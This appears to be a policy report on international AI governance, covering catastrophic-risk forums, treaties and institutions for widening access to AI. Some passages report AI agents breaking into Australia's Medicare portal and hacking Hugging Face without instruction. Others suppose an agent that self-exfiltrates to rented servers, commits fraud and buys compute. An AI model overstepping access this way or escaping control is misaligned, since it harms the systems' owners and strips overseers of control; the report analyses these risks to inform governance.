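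The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature eleven years after the IAEA was founded and entered into force almost two years later. The Agency agreed its model for full inspections only in the early 1970s. After the Iraqi programme exposed the gap in the system, the Agency took about six years to produce the Additional Protocol, and almost three decades later many states still do without it. At METR's rate, six years would bring 20 doublings, a millionfold increase. That forecast is not meant literally, but it is hard to imagine an AI treaty that could wait six years for its first major revision.

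States could save time in several ways. Trager and colleagues suggested starting with a small group of countries. They also wanted states to agree on the structure of the organisation they proposed within six months of a summit and to work out the standards separately. At METR's rate, time horizons would still roughly triple in those six months. A chip registry or Krawec's public database could begin without a treaty. A treaty could also copy the ozone agreement's quick adjustments and let a technical body change thresholds and inspection methods. But states would then have to accept rules they had not seen when they signed, which the leading AI powers may be reluctant to do.

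Inspectors would also have to work faster than nuclear inspectors, who have at least a week or so to discover missing plutonium before a state could turn it into bomb parts. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some critical change in AI could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds, although the most dangerous activities might take months. He suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing. They could watch data centres continuously and raise the alarm at once, but rival governments would first have to agree on an auditor that neither could secretly control.

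## Which existing forums deal with catastrophic risk, and how far do they reach?

Governments have held AI summits, linked their testing institutes and signed joint declarations, but no international inspectorate for frontier AI exists. Older treaties cover some of the weapons that AI might help people build.

### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit, which focused on frontier models, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, 16 developers promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Many of the governments there, though not China's, planned to propose their own risk thresholds before the next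 summit.

The Paris summit of February 2025 aimed to highlight AI's impact on society and sustainability, according to the Norwegian government's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris*. It produced a coalition of governments and companies concerned about AI's energy use, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the main declaration. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 gave most of its attention to development and access, and by then catastrophic risk was only one of many subjects. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration, almost three times as many as at the Bletchley summit.

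The new agenda suited most countries, which have no frontier developer and need skills and compute more urgently than safety thresholds. But the summits have a basic weakness in dealing with catastrophic risk, because each host chooses the agenda and no permanent staff check whether companies kept the promises they made two summits earlier.

Smaller groups of countries have also discussed access to AI models. When G7 leaders met technology executives in France in June 2026, European leaders, worried about new American export controls, asked the United States to share its latest models (The National, 2026).

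### The network of testing institutes

The Seoul summit also led to a network of government institutes that test advanced AI. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

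By mid-2025 members had run three joint tests. The first was a small trial on an open-weight model from Meta, the second compared models' safeguards in different languages, and the third tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Members ran the tests mainly to make the institutes' methods comparable.

Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a test system on each independent attempt. An institute that gives it one attempt will report a 10 per cent success rate, while an institute that gives it ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65 per cent. If governments had agreed to act at 50 per cent, only the second institute would raise the alarm, even though both had tested the same model.

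The network has expertise, but its institutes generally depend on developers to let them test unreleased models. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. China was also not one of its founding members.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security lists loss of control among those risks. The text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut the models down, including during training and internal use. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model, so a promise limited to public products would not have covered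 it.

The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and accepted that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country.

Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this promise has little effect in a country without such standards.

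The Call sets no deadlines or penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that it also lacks shared risk limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it has no means of enforcement. That criticism is fair, although a government could at least ask a developer to demonstrate its shutdown procedure.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. A day later, the Dutch government's list added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine governments and nine companies. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management.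 The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification", but this does not oblige anyone to accept inspections.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Call, so it reaches some of the companies that matter most. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion.

### What the Call for Control asks for

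Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of Norway and Finland had launched a shorter and more ambitious text. On 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed 22 signatories: the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. News reports gave slightly different numbers. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later and noted the absence of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

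The Call asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. It does not say who would make the testing mandatory, which normally takes a law. Testing before deployment could also come too late for a model that a company is already using internally. The Call also asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

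The boldest request is that members of the United Nations consider setting up an international body that could set standards, "enable verification", and call governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of ability. These three powers would have very different requirements.

To set standards, the institution would need technical experts, a voting rule and a quick way to revise its decisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization offers a model. Its council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard then applies by default, without states having to ratify each change, and a state that does not intend to follow it must notify the organisation. But experts cannot decide by vote how much risk is acceptable, and governments have failed to agree on that since Seoul.

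An institution meant to "enable verification" could have a narrow or a broad role. A modest one might write test methods and approve independent evaluators, leaving national regulators to deal with the companies. It could start with a budget and a good laboratory. An institution with its own inspectors would need a treaty, and the United States and China would have to let them in. Even the modest version would need access to models before release, and probably to versions without the usual safeguards, because safeguards can block dangerous answers that a model could otherwise give.

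The power to convene states is of little use if nobody reports the danger or knows what to do about it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, looked at how other fields prepare for emergencies by deciding in advance who must notify whom. Nuclear safety has a standard scale for classifying incidents, so officials do not have to argue about terms during a crisis. International health rules require governments to report possible emergencies by a deadline. American infrastructure operators have standing channels through which a lead agency can bring them together.

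The Medicare breach shows what such a duty could achieve. OpenAI's security team had a record of the episode at least 29 days before the company emailed Australia. Health rules give a government 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization once it has assessed an event as a possible international emergency. A similar deadline for developers would have cut that delay to a day. Only better monitoring could have shortened the weeks between the break-in and the security team's record of it.

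States would also have to know where the thresholds are. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must contribute enough money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players do not know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among those who want to cooperate. AI negotiators are in much the same position, because nobody knows at what level of ability a model becomes uncontrollable.

Mengesha proposes a public register of responses to possible crises. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan describing what would make them act and what they would do. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself. A cloud provider might plan to suspend the accounts involved, and the developer might plan to warn its own government. The register's staff could compare the plans and discover that nobody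 intended to warn the other cloud providers. Companies with good plans might gain an advantage in public contracts, and companies that failed to follow their plans could forfeit a deposit.

Mengesha thinks transparency may improve coordination a great deal even without legal commitments. This is plausible for warnings, since everyone gains from knowing whom to call, but less so if the right response is to stop development, because a company that stops alone may lose its lead. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows its required safeguards to be lowered if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. Anthropic has been open about this, but that does not remove the incentive to race.

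It is also unclear what the assembled governments could do. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 senior staff at several leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for government help to build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. A meeting held before such tools exist might produce only another declaration.

Some campaigners do not want to wait for a new institution. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urged every country to license AI systems, make companies liable for harm, halt the most dangerous development and bar companies that break basic safety rules from its market. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, also called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. National laws could come sooner than a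 UN body, but most of the 20 countries behind the Call have no frontier developer to license. Their main leverage would be access to their markets, which is much stronger if they use it together.

### Treaties on particular weapons

Several existing bodies deal with the weapons through which AI might cause mass death. Their great advantage is that states have already accepted the basic prohibitions and do not need to agree on how dangerous AI is.

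The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons, and nearly every state belongs to it. It also requires each party to prevent anyone on its territory from developing them. One could read this as a duty to stop companies from releasing models that give detailed help to weapon-makers, but the convention dates from the early 1970s and its parties have agreed no rule on AI. The convention has no inspectors and only a tiny support staff. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block action.

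The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is far better equipped, with its own inspectors and laboratories, and it has verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members declared. Its founding treaty covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so a new nerve agent designed by AI would already be illegal. But its routine inspections cover declared chemical plants. Inspectors have no right to examine a developer's AI model, and they would probably not find a small group that used one to make a poison in a rented workshop.

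Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have made much less progress. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a convention on conventional weapons, but they decide by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin at the convention's review conference in November, according to Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute. On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to start negotiating. A treaty could keep people in charge of decisions to kill, but it would not cover an AI system that escaped from a company's test.

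Some of the most important states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Russia has made no equivalent commitment. These promises are not binding, and outsiders cannot check whether states keep them, but a sensible government would have little reason to refuse them.

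Their main weakness is that they cover only the final decision. If an early-warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president has a few minutes to respond, a human still gives the order, but the false report has largely determined it. Guterres gave a broader warning, calling the possible use of AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

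### The Security Council

Guterres was speaking to the Security Council, the only international body that can impose binding duties on every state and enforce them with sanctions or military force. The Council first discussed AI in 2023 and has done so several times since. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, briefed its members. According to Aguirre, they asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

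The 24 November debate was about resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Guterres wanted common minimum standards for frontier systems, shared methods for verifying their risks, and a multilateral framework for managing them with independent oversight. He also argued that AI companies should be accountable in the way makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology are. The Council could turn some of this into law, but an open debate mainly lets governments state their positions.

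In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, even if the state has not joined a treaty. A similar resolution could require states to protect dangerous AI models from theft and to punish anyone who steals or sells one. Rules that apply to every state would be very useful here, because weak security in one state could endanger all the others. The Council might succeed in adopting such a resolution, since its permanent members have a common interest in keeping these models from terrorists.

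The United States and China could each veto a Security Council resolution that limited their own developers. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day before the September briefing, while China is not opposed to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

### Who deals with loss of control?

Suppose an AI agent copies itself to rented servers in three countries, earns money through fraud and pays for more computing power. Because it has made no weapon and attacked no state, the biological and chemical weapons bodies would have nothing to inspect, and the autonomous weapons talks would not apply. Even cybercrime law fits badly, because the main treaty, the Budapest Convention, requires its parties to criminalise intentional access to a computer without permission, and the developer may not have intended such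 access.

The incidents of 2026 were much milder but had the same legal features. That summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, and another OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal without being instructed to. Weapons treaties mostly cover what states and people do on purpose, whereas loss of control begins when a system does something nobody wanted.

Treaties on particular hazards could still limit the damage. An uncontrolled AI system that tried to cause mass death might need a pathogen, a toxic chemical or access to a nuclear arsenal. Strict controls on laboratories and launch systems would obstruct it much as they obstruct a terrorist. These controls are worth having even if fears about loss of control turn out to be exaggerated.

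But this hazard-by-hazard approach guards only against routes to disaster that people have already thought of. An AI system could also do enormous harm through power grids, banks or several small failures at once. Mengesha gives the example of a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biological laboratory, which would leave cyber and health officials each responsible for half of the problem. The approach also begins too late, when a dangerous model already exists. Someone has to monitor how developers train their models and use them internally, and be able to make the developers stop.

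The Paris Call and the Call for Control both address catastrophic risk directly, but the first is voluntary and the second proposes an institution that does not exist. For now, reducing the risk depends on what developers choose to do and what national regulators can require of them. The table compares the forums by the five criteria for institutional fit.

| Forum | Members | Information | Authority | Expertise | Speed |
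|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Broad, but signatories vary | What governments and companies volunteer | None | Borrowed from invited experts | One every 6 to 12 months or so |
| Network of testing institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Models that developers agree to share | None over developers | Strong on testing AI | Joint tests within months |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on 10 November 2026 | What signatories disclose | Promises without penalties | Companies and testing institutes | Quick to sign, but no deadlines |
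| Institution in the Call for Control | Undecided; leaders from 20 countries back the idea | Would need access to unreleased models | Would need a treaty to send inspectors | Would have to recruit it | Probably years to create |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly every state | Mostly states' own reports | Binding ban, no inspectorate | Biology more than AI | Slow |
| Chemical weapons organisation | Nearly every state | Inspections of declared sites | Binding ban with inspectors | Chemistry more than AI | Regular inspections, slow to change rules |
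| Autonomous weapons talks | Main military powers | No access to secret programmes | None without a treaty | Military and legal | No treaty after 12 years |
| Nuclear-launch promises | United States, China, Britain and France, but not Russia | No outside checks | Political promises only | Military | Quick to make |
| Security Council | 15 states, with American and Chinese vetoes | Briefings from others | Can bind every state if nobody uses a veto | Little of its own | Can meet within hours, but may deadlock |

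## Which bodies can widen access to AI research and tools?

A university department that needs a model to answer medical questions in its local language might want to use an existing model, adapt one, study how one works internally, or train its own. All four are forms of access, but they require different inputs, so a body that supports one may be no help with another.

### Four kinds of access

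| What the researchers want to do | What they need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model | A subscription and a reliable internet connection | Price, and a supplier who can end the service |
| Adapt a model | Its weights (the trained parameters), some compute, local data and an engineer | Many languages have little digital text |
| Study a model's internals | The weights, or special access from the developer, and specialist researchers | Developers of closed models rarely give outsiders such access |
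| Train a frontier model | Tens of thousands of chips, huge amounts of data and power, and an experienced team | Cost |

Letting people use existing models is the easiest kind of access to provide, but the models may serve them poorly. Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report on a summit in Barbados. Subscribers who notice these faults can do little to correct them.

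A subscriber also depends on the supplier. At the same summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale. The developer can already cut off access to its models, and a small country has little power to prevent that.

Open-weight models remove much of this dependence. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, when it was among the strongest models in the world. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the department would need at least 18 of them just to load the model.

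### Where the compute is

Most of the world's AI chips are in a few countries. In a 2025 study of some 500 AI supercomputers, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people, had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the performance, up from 40 per cent in 2019, so university researchers have a shrinking share even in rich countries.

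These figures are rough because the study covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and new data centres have probably changed the shares since. In 2025, researchers at Oxford University looked at where cloud companies offered AI chips for rent. They found data centres offering them in only 32 countries, with very few in Africa or South America. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of these data centres.

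Researchers in a country without AI chips can still rent them abroad. A researcher in Lusaka, for example, can rent a chip in Frankfurt, but she must pay in foreign currency, and her country's law may prohibit sending patients' records abroad. Her government also has no say over who gets access first when chips are scarce.

### What $100,000 buys

Suppose the department has $100,000 to spend in one year. The table uses rounded prices: $2.50 an hour to rent an H100 chip, $20 a month for a standard subscription to a leading model, and $10,000 for a year of postgraduate training with a living allowance. Chip rental prices vary considerably between suppliers, and the training cost is an assumption for a country with low living costs.

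| If the whole sum goes on | Calculation | The department gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | 100,000 ÷ 2.50 | 40,000 chip-hours, or between four and five chips running all year |
| Model subscriptions | 100,000 ÷ (12 × 20) | Subscriptions for 416 people |
| Trained staff | 100,000 ÷ 10,000 | 10 people |

Whether 40,000 chip-hours is a lot depends on what the department does with them. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. The department might adapt a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters by training it further on 10 billion tokens of local text, which would take 4.2 × 10^20 calculations. An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second would finish in about 290 hours, for about $730.

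Training a frontier model that takes 10^26 calculations would need 69 million chip-hours and cost about $174 million at the same price, which is more than 1,700 years of the department's budget. Even running Kimi K3 would use up a year's budget in about ten weeks, because suppliers usually rent H100s in servers of eight and the department would need three servers, at $60 an hour in total.

So the department can afford to adapt a small model many times, if it can find 10 billion tokens of text and someone who knows how to clean it. It would probably do best to spend most of the money on people. For example, $60,000 would train six people, $30,000 would pay for about 40 attempts at adapting the model, and the remaining $10,000 would buy 41 subscriptions for comparison. A programme that offered only free chip time would not meet the department's most pressing need.

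### A shared laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the most popular model for pooling AI research. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, when few of them could have paid for a leading accelerator alone. It now has 25 member states, which contribute according to national income, and it spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year. Its physicists discovered the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012. One of its staff also invented the World Wide Web, which CERN made free for anyone to use.

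Some of CERN's model would work well for an AI laboratory. States could use the same formula to share the cost, and researchers would not have to move there. About 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries already share the work of analysing data from CERN's largest accelerator.

But CERN had no commercial rivals, while Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital investment in 2025, about 200 times CERN's annual budget. Much of that was for AI. The members of an AI laboratory would also have to keep replacing its chips, whereas an accelerator can produce good science for decades. A CERN for AI could therefore give many researchers the means to study and adapt models, but it would struggle to match the companies at training them.

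Poorer countries might also be left out of it, since CERN's members are mostly European. SESAME, a smaller laboratory in Jordan that produces intense X-rays for research, may offer a way around this. It opened in 2017, and its members include Iran, Israel and Pakistan. It saved money by reusing parts of an old German machine, and a regional AI laboratory could start just as modestly.

### Buying together

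Gavi, the vaccine alliance, makes most of its bulk purchases through UNICEF, and manufacturers accept lower prices in return for large, predictable orders. In 2016 UNICEF announced contracts for a vaccine against five childhood diseases at an average of 84 US cents a dose, about half the previous price. Gavi has helped countries vaccinate more than a billion children since 2000.

COVAX, which Gavi helped to lead, tried to do the same for Covid-19 vaccines when rich countries were competing for them. It planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but shipped its billionth only in January 2022. Rich governments had signed their contracts earlier, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports when its own cases surged. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, but many arrived too late to do as much good as they could have.

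A group of universities could likewise bargain for subscriptions and chip time. India's government already does this nationally. It has arranged for companies to supply more than 38,000 AI chips and subsidises their use, so Indian researchers and start-ups pay about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. At that price, the department's $100,000 would buy more than three times as many chip-hours.

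An AI purchasing pool would need different contracts from Gavi's. Long contracts for vaccines suit both sides because a vaccine that works today will still work in five years. A five-year contract for one AI model would leave the universities paying for something outdated, so they would need the right to switch. Export restrictions could also disrupt the pool's supply, as they did COVAX's. European leaders had a similar worry about American models at the G7 meeting in June 2026, and they had far more bargaining power than a group of African universities would.

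### A research network for neglected users

CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres founded in 1971, breeds crops for farmers too poor to interest seed companies. Donors pay for the research, and the centres share their seeds with national programmes, which breed them further to suit local soils and tastes. In 2020 the economist Julian Alston and colleagues estimated that the benefits were worth about ten times the cost. But the early wheat and rice varieties did best on irrigated land, and much of Africa gained little from them for decades.

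This is probably the closest match for the university's problem. A similar network could choose or train a good open-weight model, collect text and recordings in neglected languages, and help national teams adapt the model. To avoid repeating the early mistake, it would have to work on languages with little text from the beginning, instead of those where quick results are likely.

The network could keep copies of models too, much as CGIAR's gene banks preserve hundreds of thousands of seed samples. These copies may soon matter because, according to Chatham House, Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. A restriction could stop future downloads but would not erase copies that others already had.

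The comparison with seeds no longer holds once the model is ready, because a farmer can save grain from one harvest to plant the next, while a hospital needs compute every time it uses the model. A network that handed out models without helping to pay for the compute would leave many of them unused.

### Loans from development banks

Development banks can provide much larger sums than research donors. In 2011, for example, the World Bank agreed to help Liberia and Sierra Leone pay for their first connections to an undersea internet cable. The connections made faster internet possible, but making it cheap also required local networks and competition between providers.

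Such loans suit long-lasting AI infrastructure, such as power lines, cables and buildings, much better than they suit chips. The World Bank's cheapest loans often run for 30 years or more, so a government that borrowed to buy chips could still be repaying the loan 25 years after throwing them away. Renting compute, or paying for it with grants, would be safer. Borrowing also requires a finance ministry to rank AI above other needs, which it may reasonably refuse to do in a country with frequent power cuts.

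### Who offers access now

The most prominent proposal is the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to support skills, data and affordable compute. In New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion. If the fund shared that equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get a one-off sum of about $23 million. This would train many people and pay for a modest computing centre, but it is about an eighth of the cost of the frontier training run above.

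The fund was still a proposal on 23 November 2026, when Guterres promoted it in Barbados, and allAfrica's report mentions no pledges. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take it up.

Other UN bodies already do practical work. The International Telecommunication Union, whose members include nearly every state, offers AI courses with its partners and helps to extend internet access. It estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, and cheaper AI subscriptions would not help them. The World Bank and the African Development Bank are trying to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030, which could widen access to AI as much as many AI programmes do.

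The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the African Development Bank launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. UNDP staff visited the bank in October to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that work will begin in five countries. The bank has projected that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's economy, but this upper estimate assumes that people across the continent can use the technology.

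Foundations, companies and governments have also set up funds for AI in the public interest. The largest is probably Current AI, which France and several partners launched at the Paris summit. As the table shows, most of the large sums in this field are goals.

| Scheme | Goal | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | $3 billion | Still a proposal in November 2026 |
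| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $10 billion | Preparing to start in five countries in October 2026 |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion over five years | $400 million committed at its launch in February 2025 |
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | African governments backed the plan in Kigali in April 2025 |

Adding these goals together would be misleading because development banks often count private investment they hope to attract, and two schemes may count the same data centre.

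Regional compute schemes have achieved more. By late 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which combine public supercomputers with technical help for researchers and small companies. The factories are a good model for sharing compute between countries, but they mainly serve Europeans. Africa has no public scheme of comparable size.

The United States and China also promote access as part of their foreign policy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, data centres, models and applications, with support from federal lenders. China relies more on open-weight models and on training people. Chatham House reports that China has outlined plans for about 5,000 training places through cooperation centres linked to groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. If 50 countries shared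 the places equally, each would get 100, which would help a small country but make little difference in one as large as Indonesia.

Both programmes could deliver equipment and skills faster than the UN. But each government will favour its own companies and allied countries, and export controls limit what some countries can buy. A university that builds its courses and software around one country's products may also find it expensive to switch to another's later.

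### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an international organisation centred on access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. For almost a year it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, as Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) observed in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* a month before the signing. They compared 15 AI initiatives and found no other established body that was open to every state, applied no test of political values and put development first.

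On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before then, no country had formally announced that it would join. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). His presence gave WAICO some of the UN's prestige, although it operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) noted.

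Eight more states soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list does not include the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 members, according to *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. China is the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier, so at present it would be the main supplier and most other members would be its customers.

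#### Aims and services

In an article-by-article review of the agreement, the legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) lists the organisation's four aims: to develop people-centred AI that is available to all, create a fair and open environment for its development, narrow the gap in access, and deal with its risks. The organisation may work only on civilian AI. It is supposed to match members that need AI products or services with those that can supply them, help members build their skills, coordinate their strategies and technical standards, and encourage joint research and open-source software.

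SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, says WAICO's priorities will be capacity building, the matching service and support for the UN's work on AI. The agreement gives a researcher little idea of what she could apply for. If the university were in Zambia, a founding member, it might one day get a training course, help with an open-weight model or an introduction to a supplier. But WAICO had announced no grants or computing centre by early December 2026, and China's 5,000 training places run through other groups.

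The matching service could be useful to a health ministry that does not know what is available. It could also become a sales channel for Chinese companies, since they have the most to sell. SESEC sees a resemblance to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether members will shape common standards or adopt Chinese ones. One could test this by checking whether the service also lists suppliers from outside China and whether members can get help adapting a non-Chinese model.

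#### Voting

WAICO has a Council of all its members, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat. At least two thirds of the members must attend a Council meeting. They try to agree by consensus, and if that fails, a proposal needs two thirds of the members "present and voting". With 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend, and if all 20 voted, 14 would have to be in favour. (Magliveras gives the number as 13, but that is just short of two thirds of 20.)

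This rule gives China no veto. If all 37 members on the August list voted, a proposal would need 25 votes, so the 13 African members could block it by voting together. They might not do so, because China hosts the organisation and may pay for much of its work.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, in early November 2026, according to 第一财经. Magliveras worries that WAICO might start with three members, that two could hold a meeting, and that one of those two could then take decisions alone. But one vote out of two is short of a two-thirds majority, so both would have to agree unless one abstained and the rules ignored abstentions. The broader worry is fair, since an organisation with three members would have little claim to speak for the developing world.

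#### Money

WAICO has not published a budget. Magliveras explains that the Council will set members' annual contributions using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and may also consider how much each member can afford. There, the highest class pays 50 units and the least developed countries pay half a unit, so a top-class member would pay a hundred times as much as one of the poorest.

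That is generous to poor members, but they can't tell from it how large a unit will be. The postal union's regular budget is only tens of millions of Swiss francs a year. A similar sum would pay for an office in Shanghai, some experts and many courses, but not much compute.

WAICO may also charge for projects and accept money from governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and gifts must not distort the organisation's aims. These sources could bring in much more than members' fees. They could also make WAICO dependent on a few Chinese companies, and the Council could then keep the organisation independent only by turning down money it badly needed.

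### Matching the help to the need

A few willing donors can begin to widen access without waiting for every state to join. The UN is still the best place for countries to say what they need, since 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica. WAICO's members include many of the countries that need help and one of the two strongest suppliers, so it could do useful work without the United States, although its members would have less choice of technology.

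A fund for AI access would find it harder to measure its results than Gavi, which could count doses and vaccinated children. Counting course certificates or chip-hours would not show whether anyone got better medical advice. The fund should test models in the languages and clinics where people will use them. These tests would also show whether the next grant should go to data, staff or machines.

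The development banks have money for this work, but the UN fund has only a funding target, and WAICO has not yet announced its formula for sharing costs. Expertise is more widely spread. The telecommunication union understands networks, UNDP knows how to run projects with weak ministries, and the World Bank knows how to finance power stations. None has much experience adapting AI models, so they would need universities and companies for that work.

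A slow body can still finance a power line, because the line will be useful to whatever AI exists when it is ready. But a committee that takes two years to approve subscriptions or chip time will probably buy the wrong ones. It would make sense for the banks to finance power and connections, for a purchasing pool to buy compute on short contracts, and for a network like CGIAR to adapt models and train people. WAICO could take part in any of these if it publishes a budget and lets members choose their suppliers. The university would still rely on someone else's frontier model, but it would be much harder to cut off if it had the weights on its own disk and staff who knew how to change them.

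## Can one scientific panel serve all three problems?

All three problems require fact-finding, which is the easiest job to share between them. If a panel measures how often a model gives dangerous medical advice, every government can use the answer, and none has to admit inspectors or change its laws first. The panel needs good researchers, a modest budget and the freedom to publish.

A panel that reviews published research inherits the gaps in that research. It may also report too late, or choose questions that matter to only some of its readers. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* points out that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is political, although the UN calls its new AI panel strictly scientific. The criticism is fair, because no experiment can show whether a panel should study welfare software or pathogens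 next.

### How the climate panel works

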